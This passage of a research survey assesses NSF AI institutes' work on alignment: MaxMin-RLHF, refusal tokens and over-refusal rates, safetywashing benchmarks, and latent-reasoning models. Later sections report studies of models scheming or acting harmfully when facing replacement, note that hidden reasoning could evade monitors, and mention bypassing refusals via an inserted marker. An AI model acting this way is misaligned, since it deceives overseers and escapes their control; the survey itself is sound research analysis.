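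Only *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges the TRAILS award. *REAL* (2024), another paper on aligning language models, credits the NSF AI Institute in Dynamic Systems, which is not one of the trustworthy-AI institutes.

The table also includes the plans of ARIA and the Delaware institute, and two projects by TRAILS professors that Open Philanthropy paid for.

| Work | Closest meaning of alignment | Institute credited |
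|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Following intentions | TRAILS, among several funders |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Fitting preferences | None |
| *GenARM* | Fitting preferences | None |
| *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* | Preferences compared with what helps users | None |
| *REAL* | Fitting preferences | AI Institute in Dynamic Systems |
| ARIA's alignment research | Following intentions | ARIA (plans only) |
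| Delaware's Institute for Human-AI Cooperation | Following intentions | The institute itself (plans only) |
| Huang's tests for evasive behavior | Preventing goals of its own | None |
| Goldstein and Panda's study of encoded reasoning | Preventing goals of its own | None |

### How a model learns from human feedback

*MaxMin-RLHF* is not a TRAILS result, but it deals with a problem that the institute's research on participation leaves open, which is how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. It starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fit a language model to preferences:

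1. Developers train a general language model on good examples of the task.
2. People compare pairs of replies. A second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to give each reply a score r, so that

   P(reply 1 beats reply 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

   If the replies score 2 and 1, the better one should win about 73% of the time.
3. Developers train the language model to maximize

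   average reward − β × (distance from the model in step 1).

   The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well, and β sets how strict it is.

The formula in step 2 assumes that everybody shares one set of scores. Suppose 80% of raters always choose a long, cheerful reply and 20% always choose a short one. The long reply wins 80% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, which represents a mild preference that no rater has.

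Step 3 can make the imbalance much worse. If the model was equally likely to write either reply at the start, then after optimal training in step 3 it writes the long one with odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as the split among raters. With β = 0.1, they are about a million to one, and people who wanted a short reply will practically never get one.

A smaller group also loses more in the pooling itself. With two groups, the pooled preference differs from a group's own by

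(1 − η) × (the disagreement between the groups),

where η is the group's share of the raters. The 20% group is off by 80% of the disagreement, and the 80% group by only 20% of it. Chakraborty and colleagues prove, for a simplified type of reward model, that a single reward leaves such a group with a model that falls short of the best one for it. The minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences get more unusual.

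### Helping the worst-off group

Their solution is to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off, an egalitarian rule from the theory of social choice. In this example, 80% of users belong to the large group and 20% to the small one, and the model must always choose the same option:

| Option | Value to the large group | Value to the small group | Average over all users | Value to the worst-off group |
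|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

Ordinary averaging picks A, which is worthless to a fifth of the users. The max-min rule picks C, which everyone finds fairly good. In symbols, the training looks for the model π that maximizes

min over groups u of Rᵤ(π) − β × (distance from the original model),

where Rᵤ(π) is the average reward that group u gets from π.

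Developers usually do not know who belongs to which group, so the method infers the groups from people's choices. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In each round of training after that, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

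The team first tried max-min training on film reviews with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In their artificial data, 80% of raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with one reward model produced text that was very positive but too long for the minority, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 simulated human raters from two groups with different tastes. After four rounds of sorting, the method put every simulated user in the right group. The baselines were models trained with a single reward on different mixes of the two groups. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers were better than those of the original Tulu2-7B. The win rates below are averages over three pairs of groups, and the accuracy figures are for the first pair only.

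| Training (first group : second group) | Reward model accuracy, first group | Reward model accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57% | 57% |

The accuracy figures support the argument well. Once the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, the reward model predicted the second group's choices no better than chance, and at ten to one it did worse.

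The evidence for the solution is weaker. The max-min model seems to have learned from an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 baseline, and the second group gains only about four points over that baseline. The test had 50 prompts for each pair of groups, too few to establish a difference that small. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and served as the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about how real people disagree.

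A common objection to max-min is that it gives a small group great weight, because the formula does not account for group size. If the small group in the example were 1% of users instead of 20%, the rule would still pick C. Out of 100 users, 99 would each lose 0.3 so that one could gain 0.6. A tiny group with extreme tastes, or one that joined the ratings to influence the model, could have the same power.

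The rule also has to compare one group's rewards with another's, and pairwise choices don't provide enough information to do that. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. But the group would then look much better off, and the training might stop helping it. Developers therefore need another way to put the groups on a common scale, and whoever sets that scale has a lot of influence over the result.

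These objections are strongest when groups are tiny or their tastes are extreme. In the original example, the large group still gets 0.7, which many people would consider fair if it means including a fifth of the users. Developers can also train a separate model for each group. This avoids the compromise in a personal assistant, but it doesn't help a public agency that has to give everybody the same answer.

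### Controlling refusals

The one alignment paper that TRAILS can claim is about a more practical matter, how often a model refuses requests. A model that refuses too rarely may help with a crime or make up information it has no access to. If it refuses too often, it becomes irritating to use, as happened with the chat version of Llama 2. Developers usually adjust the refusal rate by retraining the model with more or fewer examples of refusals. That is expensive, and different users may want different rates.

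Jain and colleagues, whose lead author also led the 2023 study of simple jailbreak defenses, added a marker to the start of every reply in the training data. One marker introduces refusals and another introduces answers. The trained model therefore begins each reply by choosing a marker, and the probability p that it gives to the refusal marker indicates how strongly it leans toward refusing. The developer picks a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if

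p > T.

Lowering the threshold T produces more refusals without retraining. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model corrects the author to H. G. Wells when the threshold is low, but answers "1952" when it is high.

The team also tried separate markers for five kinds of request: those that are dangerous, are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the system's abilities, or treat the AI as a person, for example by asking its opinion on climate change. They trained Llama-3 8B on ordinary conversations plus about 10,000 refusals. In most versions they also added about 1,000 "contrast" examples, acceptable questions that resemble ones the model should refuse.

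The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 acceptable requests that looked similar. A larger Llama model judged the replies and agreed with the researchers' own labels about 91% of the time in a sample of 150. The baselines were the same model without refusal training and without markers.

| Training and settings | Dangerous requests refused | Acceptable look-alikes refused | F1 score for refusals |
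|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 55.2% | 1.3% | 0.644 |
| Plus refusals, no marker | 99.2% | 31.8% | 0.900 |
| Plus refusals and contrast examples, no marker | 99.2% | 18.2% | 0.918 |
| The same, with one refusal marker | 99.5% | 13.3% | 0.940 |
| The same, with five refusal markers | 99.2% | 11.6% | 0.935 |
| One marker, threshold lowered to 0.1 | 100% | 22.8% | 0.938 |
| Five markers, threshold lowered to 0.1 for two kinds of request | 98.7% | 11.9% | 0.946 |

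The F1 scores make all the trained models look better than they are, because the model should refuse most of the requests in the test. A model that refused everything would score 0.84. The share of acceptable questions that a model refuses is more informative. Contrast examples lowered it from 32% to 18%, and the marker lowered it further to 13%, with no loss in general ability. Much of the improvement therefore came from better training data, which a developer could use without the marker.

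The separate markers allow finer adjustments. Lowering the threshold for two kinds of request raised correct refusals of those kinds by 5 and 8 points and hardly affected acceptable questions. When a single threshold was lowered for everything, the model refused 23% of the acceptable questions.

Jain and colleagues also found that a model trained to refuse only questions about events too recent to be in its training data began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, which it had almost always answered before. Adding an equal number of contrast examples prevented this.

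The markers are not completely reliable. In the main test, the model chose the answer marker 323 times but refused anyway in 46 of those cases. The researchers also assumed that users were not malicious. A person who could insert the answer marker might get around a refusal, so a company would have to prevent users from inserting it.

This is alignment in the sense of following intentions, but only those of whoever sets the threshold. The method lets a school, a hospital and an adult at home each choose a different setting for medical questions, as they might want to. It does not help decide what to do when a user wants fewer refusals and society wants more. DynaGuard, a guard model from another study that TRAILS helped fund, is similar because it checks a chatbot against whatever rules a company writes.

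TRAILS may have paid for only a small part of the work. Jain did most of it as an intern at the bank Capital One, and the acknowledgments also list DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, another NSF grant and Open Philanthropy.

### What ARIA plans to do

When NSF made alignment a requirement of its "Strengthening AI" theme, it planned two or more awards. ARIA was the only institute in the 2025 round that clearly came from this theme. Its award runs from October 2025 to September 2030, and NSF had committed the first $4 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov.

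The award abstract follows the theme's three goals. Under grounding, the researchers want models that learn cause and effect, and better ways to evaluate those models. Under instructability, they plan to study how people interact with AI and come to trust it, and to develop methods for describing what happens inside a model.

In their work on alignment, the researchers will first try to define precisely what it means for a system to be aligned. They will then turn these definitions into experiments and develop measures that work in "complex ethical and social contexts". Starting with definitions makes sense for mental health. For example, a woman with social anxiety might ask an assistant to write an excuse for missing a party. Writing it would follow her request, but she may have started using the assistant to go out more, and her therapist may have told her to attend. Researchers cannot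 measure whether the assistant is aligned until they decide how much each of these wishes counts.

Ellie Pavlick, ARIA's director, told The Brown Daily Herald (2025) that the institute chose mental health because it involves many of the hardest problems for current AI. The need is also large. More than one in five Americans lives with a mood, anxiety or substance use disorder, and cost, poor transportation and stigma keep many from getting care. One idea is an assistant that uses smartwatch data to offer encouragement or feedback on a person's goals. The researchers would have to work out how to protect privacy and when to involve a therapist.

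Dartmouth College leads this practical side of the research. Its researchers will build AI into devices and wearable sensors to give users personalized assessments and help, according to Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins New National Center on AI and Mental Health* (2025). The university's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health lists Lisa Marsch as the leader of the work on behavioral and mental health.

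ARIA also has a more immediate aim, because people already discuss their problems with general chatbots. Pavlick wants safeguards against replies that reinforce delusions or increase someone's distress, Brown University reported. Delusions illustrate the gap between preferences and intentions, since a person with a delusion may well prefer the reply that agrees with it. Training on users' ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

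The longer-term plan is less certain to help. Pavlick argues that an assistant for vulnerable people must understand the person well and know how its own behavior affects the world. Brown University added that language models have no mental model of the world and do not understand chains of cause and effect. Researchers dispute that claim, and it is harder to defend as models improve. Better understanding would let an assistant notice that a user is in danger, but an assistant with the wrong aim could use the same understanding to manipulate the user, so the assistant would still need to be aligned.

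A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no papers that credit ARIA. Some may exist elsewhere, and the award had been running for only 14 months by December 2026.

### The Institute for Human-AI Cooperation

On July 29, 2026, a year after announcing ARIA, NSF launched the AI Institute for Human-AI Cooperation (HAIC) with $21.5 million over five years. The network already had 29 institutes in 2025, according to its hub, NSF AIVO. The University of Delaware leads HAIC under Cathy Wu, a professor of engineering and computer science. The partners are Delaware State University, Princeton University, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Florida.

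HAIC probably came from the same solicitation as ARIA, although none of the three universities' announcements names the solicitation. Their award numbers, 2433450 for HAIC and 2433429 for ARIA, are 21 apart. For comparison, the numbers of TRAILS and ACTION, which applied in the same year under one solicitation, are nine apart. "Strengthening AI" is also the only theme in the 2023 solicitation that fits HAIC, since the others were astronomy and materials. The main evidence against this is the size of HAIC's award, because NSF had set a limit of $20 million. If HAIC did come from that solicitation, it is a fifth institute whose mandate includes alignment.

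HAIC's field is physical therapy. Its researchers want AI to act as a teammate for therapists, according to UDaily's *UD to Lead $21.5 Million NSF National AI Institute*. Early projects will concentrate on stroke, Parkinson's disease, amputations, and injuries to muscles and bones. The planned tools include:

- "digital twins", or virtual copies of patients, on which therapists can try out movements and treatments first;
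- a treadmill that imitates surfaces such as gravel and mud, combined with robots that adapt the training to each patient;
- software that watches a video of somebody exercising at home and tells them whether they are doing it correctly.

Researchers at the University of Florida will add brain-computer interfaces, which connect a patient's brain signals to a machine, and algorithms that adapt to the patient, according to the university's *UF researchers join new NSF-funded AI institute*. Much of this is medical engineering, which would succeed if it improved rehabilitation, whether or not it contributed to AI safety.

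The part closest to alignment is at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers plan systems that keep learning from experience, explain their recommendations, and "remain aligned with patient goals and ethical standards" (*Penn partners in new National Science Foundation AI Institute for Human-AI Cooperation*, 2026). HAIC's deputy director, Austin Brockmeier, wants AI to match both clinical goals and individual preferences. The two can conflict, as when a teenage soccer player wants to play in Saturday's final and the therapist wants another six weeks of rest.

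Continual learning makes the task harder. A hospital can test an ordinary model once and expect it to behave the same way next month, but it has to keep checking a model that changes as it works, because the first test gradually loses its value. A good method for checking such models would be useful well beyond physical therapy.

HAIC is too new to have results. It held its opening celebration in October at the University of Delaware's campus in Newark (Irizarry, 2026, *UD launches labs to advance human-AI cooperation*).

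### Hidden goals and deception

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarizes research on whether AI systems pursue goals of their own. Meinke and colleagues found that language models can carry out multi-step schemes to reach a goal. Lynch and colleagues placed models in simulated companies with access to sensitive information. Some of the models took harmful actions, as a disloyal employee might, when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced replacement. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and ran a game in which auditors tried to discover it. They also analyzed eight auditing techniques.

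A single arXiv search for research of this kind that credits TRAILS found nothing. This is weak evidence, partly because a search by topic can easily miss the acknowledgments at the end of a paper. The search also did not cover AI2ES, ACTION or ARIA, or research on supervising systems more capable than their overseers. An institute may therefore have funded such work.

The closest projects are Huang's tests for evasive behavior and Goldstein and Panda's study of encoded reasoning, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. Goldstein and Panda also worked on *Refusal Tokens*, so TRAILS had the expertise to study hidden goals.

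The TRAILS result most relevant to supervision is the fact-checking experiment, in which people accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People who miss ordinary mistakes are unlikely to catch deliberate deception reliably.

ARIA's plan to describe what happens inside a model could eventually help detect deception, since a hidden goal might leave internal traces even when the model's answers look fine. However, the award abstract presents the work as a way to build assistants that people can instruct and trust, and does not mention looking for deception.

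## Does any of this work bear on catastrophic risk?

A little of this work bears on catastrophic risk, though no paper credited to an institute seems to be about it. ACTION's CyberGym measures a skill that attackers could use against power grids and other vital systems. Most of the other work would help reduce that risk only indirectly, and one project that TRAILS helped fund may make advanced AI harder to monitor.

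### A test with three levels

With a long enough chain of argument, someone could link almost any AI research to preventing a catastrophe. It is more useful to sort the research by how short the chain is:

- **Direct:** catastrophic risk from AI is the stated subject.
- **Pathway:** the work measures or reduces a recognized route to catastrophe, meaning one that governments or AI companies already plan for.
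- **Indirect:** the work might help, but only if several other things go right.

In dam safety, a study of what happens when a dam bursts would be direct work. Developing a gauge that detects cracks in the wall would be pathway-level work, and research on better concrete would be indirect.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI are two clearly recognized routes to catastrophe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that US federal and state documents have listed such cyberattacks alongside biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which companies must assess and reduce.

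| Work | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Pathway | Measures how well AI agents reproduce software flaws, an early step in many cyberattacks |
| *Refusal Tokens* | Indirect | Helps a model refuse dangerous requests, but assumes that users are not malicious |
| DynaGuard | Indirect | Catches chatbots that break rules, but nobody has shown that it stops a determined attacker |
| Fact-checking experiment | Indirect | Shows how people miss an AI's mistakes, but not while supervising an agent |
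| Watermarks | Indirect | Could help trace AI-made disinformation |
| Studies of public consultations | Indirect | Could lead to better AI policy |
| AI2ES's hail and storm tools | None | Severe weather can be disastrous, but AI does not cause it |

A brief search found no institute paper that directly addresses catastrophic risk, though it could easily have missed one. The nearest candidate is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who also worked on CyberGym, co-wrote it, but its acknowledgments do not name an NSF institute. Song also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

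### What the director of TRAILS has said

Hal Daumé III takes a very different view from Song. "I definitely don't subscribe to the existential risk camp," he said in Roadmap's *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, an interview his university publicized in February 2024. He saw no evidence that anyone was close to building a rogue AI that would kill people for getting in its way, and pointed out that robot arms could barely pick up a plate. He worried about "a bad guy with an AI", and called deepfakes, misinformation and hacking realistic threats. In an undated interview, Terp's *Building AI You Can Trust*, he allowed that something could go terribly wrong but did not think it worth much worry. He expected harm of a more everyday kind, for example from the software that chooses what people see on social media.

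Of the two recognized pathways to catastrophe, Daumé therefore doubts loss of control but takes misuse seriously. The University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that he named hacking and election interference as the two misuses needing immediate attention. He worried that AI would let less skilled people run targeted phishing campaigns.

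His point about robot arms is weak, because an AI agent doesn't need them to take over a computer network. He was also talking about the chatbots of 2023, and he may have changed his mind since. GW Today reported that at the TRAILS conference in March 2026 he quoted a five-year-old's definition of a trusted thing, that it "is there to help me". The article does not mention catastrophic risk.

Daumé does agree with people who worry about extinction that current systems are "underconstrained". If someone asks an image generator for a wintry scene with a fireplace, adding a cat is probably fine but adding a naked person is not, and the user shouldn't have to say so. He calls the difficulty of conveying such unstated expectations the alignment problem.

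### The case that the work counts

CyberGym has the strongest claim to bear on catastrophic risk. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in widely used software, and the rapid rise in scores since 2025 was a useful warning that attackers would soon have better tools. But CyberGym measures the danger and doesn't reduce it, and causing a blackout would take much more than reproducing a known flaw.

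In the TRAILS fact-checking experiment, people over-relied on ChatGPT, accepting most of its wrong explanations. People might also approve a dangerous action if an AI agent gave them a convincing reason for it. This is only an inference, since the participants were checking facts and had no training as supervisors.

The TRAILS experiment has a closer link to debate, a proposed method of oversight that *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes. When an AI system knows more than its supervisor, a second system challenges its answer and the supervisor judges whether the first defended it successfully. The experiment used a simpler version, in which ChatGPT argued for and against each claim, and the results were mixed. The two sides could not answer each other, so a full debate might work better.

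*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the broadest argument. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In her example, set in 2040, years of AI-made misinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and lost jobs have weakened societies around the world. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that people no longer trust cannot restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world does not recover from these combined problems, though it might have survived any one of them.

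If Kasirzadeh is right, research on misinformation or public trust could help prevent a catastrophe even if it never mentions one. She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That example supports only half of her case, because the shock reached every country but the world recovered from it.

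Another objection is that nobody can predict how many small harms will combine. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to watch for early warnings and critical thresholds. No institute project seems to be watching for them. She also says not every social harm could contribute to a catastrophe, so her argument does not apply to all of TRAILS's work.

### Is trustworthiness research safety research?

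Harding and Kirk-Giannini would say yes in most cases. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and over-reliance. They want people to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent, instead of treating catastrophic risks from future systems as the only real subject of AI safety.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, such as a system that modifies itself or resists correction. A few papers in that group discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes useful researchers, misleads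 the public, and makes people who doubt such risks resist safety measures in general.

Their method partly explains why the field looks so broad. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning containing forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in many papers about classifying messy data, though they dropped papers that gave no clear safety motive. Their search also ended on November 1, 2023, and missed much of the work published by AI companies and on online forums, where discussion of catastrophic risk is more common.

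Even if both pairs of authors are right about the word "safety", they don't show that the institutes' work reduces catastrophic risk. A fairer hiring tool is a safety improvement by their definition, but it doesn't make a cyberattack on a power grid less likely. A better reason for optimism, from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), is that many principles relevant to preventing extinction have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics. Methods developed for one problem might therefore help with the other, but someone has to test whether they do.

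### The case that it does not

Much of the concern in late 2026 is about highly capable agents that AI companies run internally and that may have access to the companies' code and computers. The institutes rarely study agents like these. TRAILS has mostly worked with small open models and with people who use chatbots. CyberGym tests what leading commercial models can do when asked, but not whether they would misuse their access.

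Ren and colleagues raise a different problem. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so that a company could build a stronger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing", and they tested for it in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
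2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separates the models. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

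where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order in both rankings, except that the top two trade places. Two models then have d = 1 and the rest have d = 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

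The robustness results depend on the kind of test. Higher scores mean a safer model. For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Test | What the model has to withstand | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that confuse image classifiers | 98% |
| ANLI | Questions written to fool older language models | 82% |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, changed words and distracting sentences | 66% |
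| AdvGLUE++ | Questions with word changes from stronger attacks | 46% |
| GCG | Nonsense strings added to harmful requests | −28% |
| Human jailbreaks | Tricks that people wrote to get around refusals | −31% |
| PGD | Tiny calculated changes to an image | −42% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another AI model writes and improves | −43% |

A better score on a fixed collection of difficult questions may therefore show only that the model is more capable. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability. With only 26 language models, correlations of around −30% could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that resistance got worse. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may be different now that companies have had more time to train against jailbreaks.

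By this standard, research on defenses against jailbreaks is more valuable than another set of hard questions, because stronger models will probably do better on the questions anyway. One of the TRAILS seed projects on robustness is collecting such questions. The questions can still help people who rely on current models by showing where those models are weak.

Part of DynaGuard's score reflects the general ability of the model it started from, but its gain over that model is good evidence that the training method works.

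CyberGym openly measures capability, so a high correlation with capability would not be a flaw. Ren and colleagues also examined a test of hazardous knowledge, on which models that know less are rated safer. Scores on its cybersecurity part had a correlation of −86% with capability. They consider such tests hard to misuse for safetywashing, because more capable models look more dangerous. Rising scores on CyberGym are likewise a warning and should not be presented as progress on safety.

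### Reasoning that nobody can read

A language model usually writes out its steps before it answers a hard problem. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe a model they built that can do much more of the work internally before it produces each word. The team includes Tom Goldstein, who leads the technical strand of TRAILS.

An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers. This one has only eight layers, but it can repeat the middle four as often as needed:

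- e = P(x): two layers turn the text x into numbers.
- s₀ = random numbers: the model starts from a meaningless internal state.
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁): four layers update the state, looking at the input again each time.
- output = C(s_r): after r repetitions, two final layers turn the state into a prediction of the next token.

With r = 32 repetitions, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so the model learned to use more or fewer as needed.

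The extra repetitions helped a lot on difficult tasks. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the model solved none of the problems with one repetition and 35% to 42% of them with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were matched. The model could also write out steps on this test, so not all of its reasoning was hidden. On an easier test of common sense, it came close to its best score with eight repetitions.

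Some researchers argue that such designs make AI harder to monitor. If a model writes "I will delete the log so nobody notices", a person or a second model can read the plan and stop it. Here the internal state for each token is 5,280 numbers, so 32 repetitions produce about 169,000 numbers and no text for a monitor to read. Geiping and colleagues list as an advantage that the design can capture reasoning that is hard to put into words, but such reasoning would also be hard to monitor.

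The danger should not be exaggerated. All language models do some hidden calculation, and their written reasoning may not show everything that led to an answer. Geiping and colleagues examined their model's internal states and found regular patterns that researchers might learn to interpret. For example, some states circled around a point while the model processed a number in a mathematics problem. The model has only 3.5 billion parameters, and the team describes it as a proof of concept.

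Others have continued the research, and *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites several later papers on similar models. Yoshua Bengio is an author of one of them, though he also signed the statement on extinction risk. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every repetition adds delay and, in standard software, uses more memory. These demands may limit adoption. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse a fixed amount of memory with little loss of quality, but that does not remove the delay.

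The paper acknowledges the TRAILS award, so it counts as TRAILS output, but TRAILS was one of many funders. Others included DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, Capital One, Amazon and Open Philanthropy, and the Department of Energy provided the computing time for the main training run. Open Philanthropy also paid for Goldstein's study of encoded reasoning, so the same funder and professor were involved both in making reasoning less readable and in studying the risks of reasoning that people cannot read.

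### Why is there so little?

The best-documented explanation is that none of NSF's solicitations asked for research on catastrophic risk, though they did not forbid it. TRAILS money went to the latent-reasoning model even though NSF had not asked the institute to make models better at mathematics, so researchers clearly had some freedom to choose what to study.

There is also good evidence, at least at TRAILS, that researchers' own priorities help explain why so little of the work is about catastrophic risk. Daumé, the institute's director, has said he would like people to stop worrying about autonomous AI and build systems that help people. He has also described a senior colleague's advice to avoid anything companies are doing, because they will do it faster. None of the institute's 25 seed grants is about catastrophic risk. Still, a director's views do not determine what more than 100 researchers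 want to study. Furong Huang and Goldstein, for example, got private money to study evasive models and hidden reasoning.

Geiping and colleagues had enough computing power for only one large training run, so they had to choose between a single medium-sized model and several tiny ones. Academic teams cannot train anything close to a leading commercial model. But this limit explains only part of the gap in research on catastrophic risk, because much research on deception or oversight uses existing models and needs far less computing power.

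The CyberGym team tested leading models that companies had released, so access to frontier models was not a general obstacle. Access matters more for research on unreleased models and internal agents, which outsiders can study only with a company's permission. There is no public sign that an institute was refused such access.

Reviewers may have preferred other subjects to catastrophic risk, but there is no direct evidence of this. NSF does not publish the proposals it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team proposed an institute on the subject.

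AI Forge, the NSF and DARPA program that named AI control as a research area in 2026, may help to distinguish between these explanations. If many university teams apply to work on control, the earlier calls probably explain much of the gap. If few do, researchers' priorities or limited resources are more likely explanations.
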